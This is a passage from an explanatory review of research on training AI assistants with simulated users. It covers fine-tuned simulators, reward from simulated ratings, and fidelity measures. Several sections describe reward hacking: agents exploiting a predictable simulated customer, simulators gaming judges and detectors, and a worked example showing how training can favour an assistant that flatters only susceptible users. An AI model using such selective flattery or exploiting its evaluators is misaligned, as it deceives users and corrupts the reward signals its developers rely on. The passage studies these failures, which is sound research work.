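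The assistant trained with role-play fell further behind in longer conversations when its partner was the fine-tuned simulator. The gap stayed about the same with a role-playing partner, because that partner's later messages were no harder to answer than its earlier ones.

Suh and colleagues propose this kind of cross-testing as a practical substitute for tests with people. It correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer. However, it put the assistant trained with basic role-play 12 points above the original with both fine-tuned partners, while people had no preference between the two. This mismatch may have arisen because the cross-tests used the same judges as training. An assistant that had learned to please those judges would score well with any partner, so a more reliable cross-test would change the judges as well as the simulator.

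### Training on real conversations without a simulator

A developer who has enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this. They gave the assistant the beginning of a real conversation, had it write the next reply, and scored that reply with the same judges. This assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. It won 49.3% of the head-to-head comparisons with that assistant, and it beat every assistant trained with role-play.

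WildBench suits this method because it also tests a single reply to a real conversation. It cannot reward an assistant for a clarifying question that helps two messages later. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. This advantage is small, and no one has checked whether real users notice it. The evidence for using real human data is therefore stronger than the evidence for turning that data into a simulator.

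### Ratings from the simulated user

In the experiments so far, outside judges supplied the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues have the simulated user supply it instead. Before writing each message, their simulator produces a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, with five parts:

- a thought in the user's own voice
- a rating from 1 to 5
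- whether the assistant followed the instructions
- whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neither
- a few words of feedback, if there is criticism or praise.

The assistant sees only the message, but the rating can serve as its reward.

WildChat does not record what its users were thinking, so Naous and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to infer about 239,000 private assessments from the logs. They then trained simulators to produce both these assessments and the users' real messages. One published example of a simulated user's thought begins "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error", which sounds more like an observer than a user.

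This makes Gemini the source of the assumptions about what people value. It labeled 84.6% of user reactions as neutral, 14.2% as criticism and 1.3% as praise. A user who sends a neutral message might be satisfied or might have given up on part of the request, but Gemini had to assign a number either way. If it misinterpreted neutral messages, the simulator learned the same error.

Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings of replies with ratings that Gemini had inferred from the logs. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Trained simulators with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had correlations of 0.39, 0.43 and 0.45, compared with 0.37, 0.37 and 0.42 for prompted models of the same sizes. Gemini itself reached only 0.49 when prompted to play the user, probably because it then had to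 rate each reply without seeing how the real user responded.

#### Checking the ratings against real ones

These correlations measure agreement with Gemini. For a test against people, Naous and colleagues used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, in which the real users had rated the assistant. They averaged each simulator's ratings over a conversation and compared the result with the user's own rating:

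| Size of simulator | Prompted | Trained with private assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The improvement was significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Training helped mostly with document writing, where the 4-billion-parameter model's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.27.

These results show that ratings inferred from logs contain some information about real satisfaction, but a correlation of 0.4 is weak. One set of rankings accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other, so a simulator would often be wrong about which of two conversations a user liked better. Averaging over many conversations can cancel random errors but would not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long replies.

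#### Using the ratings as a reward

Naous and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulators. The reward came from either the simulator's own ratings or an outside judge with 14 billion parameters.

| Simulator | Source of reward | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Outside judge | 39.8% |
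| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Outside judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with private assessments | Outside judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with private assessments | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The simulator's own ratings worked about as well as the outside judge's. Using them also cut the computation for a training run by 55%, from 5.48 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations to 2.45 × 10<sup>19</sup>, because the developer no longer had to run a second large model after every reply.

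The differences between the trained assistants are small, and the reported variation comes from sampling each finished assistant's answers three times. This variation does not show how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the training ratings and also graded the answers in the final test, WildBench. No real users tried these assistants.

With an outside judge and real openings, replacing a prompted simulator with one fine-tuned on messages gained 0.8 points here. In the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which also used a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the gain was 5.1 points. Suh and colleagues used simulators more than three times as large and rewarded whole conversations rather than individual replies. Either difference could matter, but the benefit clearly depends on more than whether the simulator was trained on human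 data.

### Exploiting a predictable user

An assistant that practises with one simulator for long enough may learn habits that work only with that simulator. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, studied this with agents that carry out customers' requests by changing records in a database. The reward depends on how close the database is to the correct final state:

$$P_t = 1-\frac{\min\big(D(s_t,s^*),\,D(s_0,s^*)\big)}{D(s_0,s^*)}$$

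D counts the records that differ between two states, s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, s<sub>t</sub> is the current one and s\* is the target. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward for each action is the change in P that it causes. If the database starts with four differences, an action that removes one of them gets a reward of 0.25, and an action that puts it back gets −0.25. Actions that break company policy don't change the database and get a penalty.

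In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of an agent, each with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The only difference was the customer model's temperature, which was 0.1 for one copy and 1 for the other. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and it plays the role of 1/β in the noisy optimizer's formula. If a simulator at temperature 1 would choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, at temperature 0.1 it would pick the likelier one 98% of the time.

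The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and sooner. It also continued to do well in tests with DeepSeek-V3.2. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, its success on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With GPT-4.1, the agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the other agent.

Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". The agent relied on the customer for information, although it could not earn a reward through flattery, because compliments do not change database records. It might have learned, for example, a question that made DeepSeek-V3.2 reveal every detail at once but did not work on other customers. The pattern of scores fits this explanation but does not show what the agent learned.

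The decline appeared with a different simulator, and nobody measured it with people. Raising the temperature also makes a simulator more varied but not more human, because people do not differ from one another the way random word choices do. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several models as customers, varying the personas, and including users who interrupt.

Fine-tuned simulators can also become less realistic as the assistant changes during training. The simulator that Suh and colleagues used in training had learned how people replied to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and a new assistant can steer conversations into situations that those recordings don't cover. Suh and colleagues propose starting from real conversations and simulating only a few further messages, but an assistant trained this way may never learn that a question asked early can help much later in the conversation.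 Collecting new conversations with the improved assistant and retraining the simulator on them should address the problem more directly, but it brings back much of the cost of collecting human data that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Approval that the assistant can change

The risk is greater when the reward is the user's approval. Suh and colleagues cite *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) as showing that language models optimized for simulated users' feedback can learn targeted manipulation and deception.

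Training can favour an assistant that flatters only the users who reward flattery. For example, honest help might earn a rating of 4 from every simulated user, while flattery in place of help earns 5 from one user in ten and 2 from the rest. An assistant that flatters everyone averages 2.3, so training discourages it. An assistant that recognizes the susceptible users and flatters only them averages 4.1, so training favours it over honest help, which averages 4.0. The average rating barely changes, and nine users in ten see nothing wrong.

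If the reward is a database check, flattering any of these users would earn the assistant nothing unless it led them to share more information, because the target state is fixed before the conversation starts. But the assistant can gain approval either by giving users what they want or by changing how they feel about what they got.

A judge who knows the goal is an intermediate case, because the goal stays fixed during the conversation but the judge's opinion of whether the assistant met it might change. Suh and colleagues note that language model judges tend to favour long answers and text like their own. They used different judges for WildBench so that an assistant could not score well just by exploiting the judges it had trained with.

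The ratings that Naous and colleagues use also depend on a fixed goal, which the simulator has access to. But they told Gemini to consider only what a real user could notice, such as a missing section or the wrong format. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but it also means that code can get the highest rating if it looks right and then fails a week later. They did not report whether their assistants learned to exploit this.

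The effect of a simulator's realism therefore depends on whether the simulator also supplies the reward. If a simulated user overlooks the same mistakes as people but someone else does the scoring, the assistant has a reason to check its own work. If the simulated user also supplies the reward, the assistant can gain reward from every mistake that user overlooks.

### Why measures of fidelity disagree

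The success of the fine-tuned simulator seems to conflict with the User-Sim Index, which placed the similar UserLM-8B well below the best general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues did not include the simulator that Suh and colleagues built. But Gul, Laban and colleagues tested it under the name SFTUser-14B in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*:

| User | Parts of the goal conveyed | Conversations without basic faults | Conversations that pass as human | Valid conversations |
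|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 79.7% | 99.3% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 47.6% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 55.5% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 89.8% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 87.9% | 100% | 80.2% |

A conversation passes as human if at least one of three detectors classifies it as human. To count as valid, it must also convey at least 80% of the goal, end properly and be free of basic faults, such as the simulated user repeating an earlier message or starting to talk like the assistant.

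SFTUser-14B left out more than a third of its goal on average. It conveyed 88% of goals with one part, but only 40% of goals with seven. Surprisingly, it still trained the better assistant, though several features of the training probably made its omissions less harmful.

It may have helped that the opening message came from a real person. Gul and colleagues found that in real conversations of up to six turns, the first message reveals about 56% of the goal, so the simulator had less left to convey. The scoring method may also have helped. Suh and colleagues ran each training conversation five times and rewarded the assistant for doing better than its own average. If the simulator omits the same requirement all five times and this lowers each score by 3 points, scores of 8, 7, 7, 7 and 6 become 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The assistant learns from the differences between the scores, which stay the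 same.

The customer service tasks behind the User-Sim Index leave less room for error. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to have trouble with them because it learned to work from a short statement of the goal. The results of the index and the training experiment could therefore both be correct for the situations they cover.

The index also gives equal weight to features that may differ greatly in how much they affect the assistant. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how human a simulator's messages are with the quality of the assistant it trained. Similarity of meaning, the distribution of message lengths and stopping at the right time ranked the simulators in roughly the same order as the quality of their assistants, but average word length and capitalization did not. The study compared at most eight simulators, so the useful measures could easily be different for another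 task.

They therefore propose judging a simulator by how well the assistants it trains serve real people. This is the right test for a training partner, but it doesn't measure realism alone. A simulated user could train a good assistant by being unusually demanding, just as the more random customer in Zeng and colleagues' experiment trained a more robust agent.

This test also doesn't settle whether a simulator is a good basis for reward inference, which depends on how the simulator's behaviour changes with its goal. Suh and colleagues and Naous and colleagues gave their simulators goals that were language models' summaries of the conversations. If a summary misstated what someone wanted, the simulator learned to connect that person's messages with the wrong goal, and the judges then rewarded the assistant for pursuing it.

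#### Training a simulator to score well

Developers could improve simulators faster if realism were easier to measure, but a measure can stop working once simulators are trained to score well on it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. When a language model judge rewarded it for resembling the real reply, its scores rose steadily, but it learned to write long, overly accommodating replies. The average log-probability it gave to what people had really said fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 if it could reason before answering.

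Training on the real replies raised the log-probability to −1.72. Reasoning raised it further, to −1.24, provided the model was rewarded only for thoughts that made the real reply more likely. In a blind comparison, two annotators preferred this model's reply to the real one 49.75% of the time. They never preferred a reply from either model trained with the judge.

Gul and colleagues had a similar problem while training UserLM-2.0. They rewarded it for fooling a detector trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. With a fixed detector, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed as human in the final tests, compared with 42.0% when it was trained without any reward for naturalness. Retraining the detector every 25 steps, to account for changes in the simulator's behavior, raised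 the pass rate to 71.8%.
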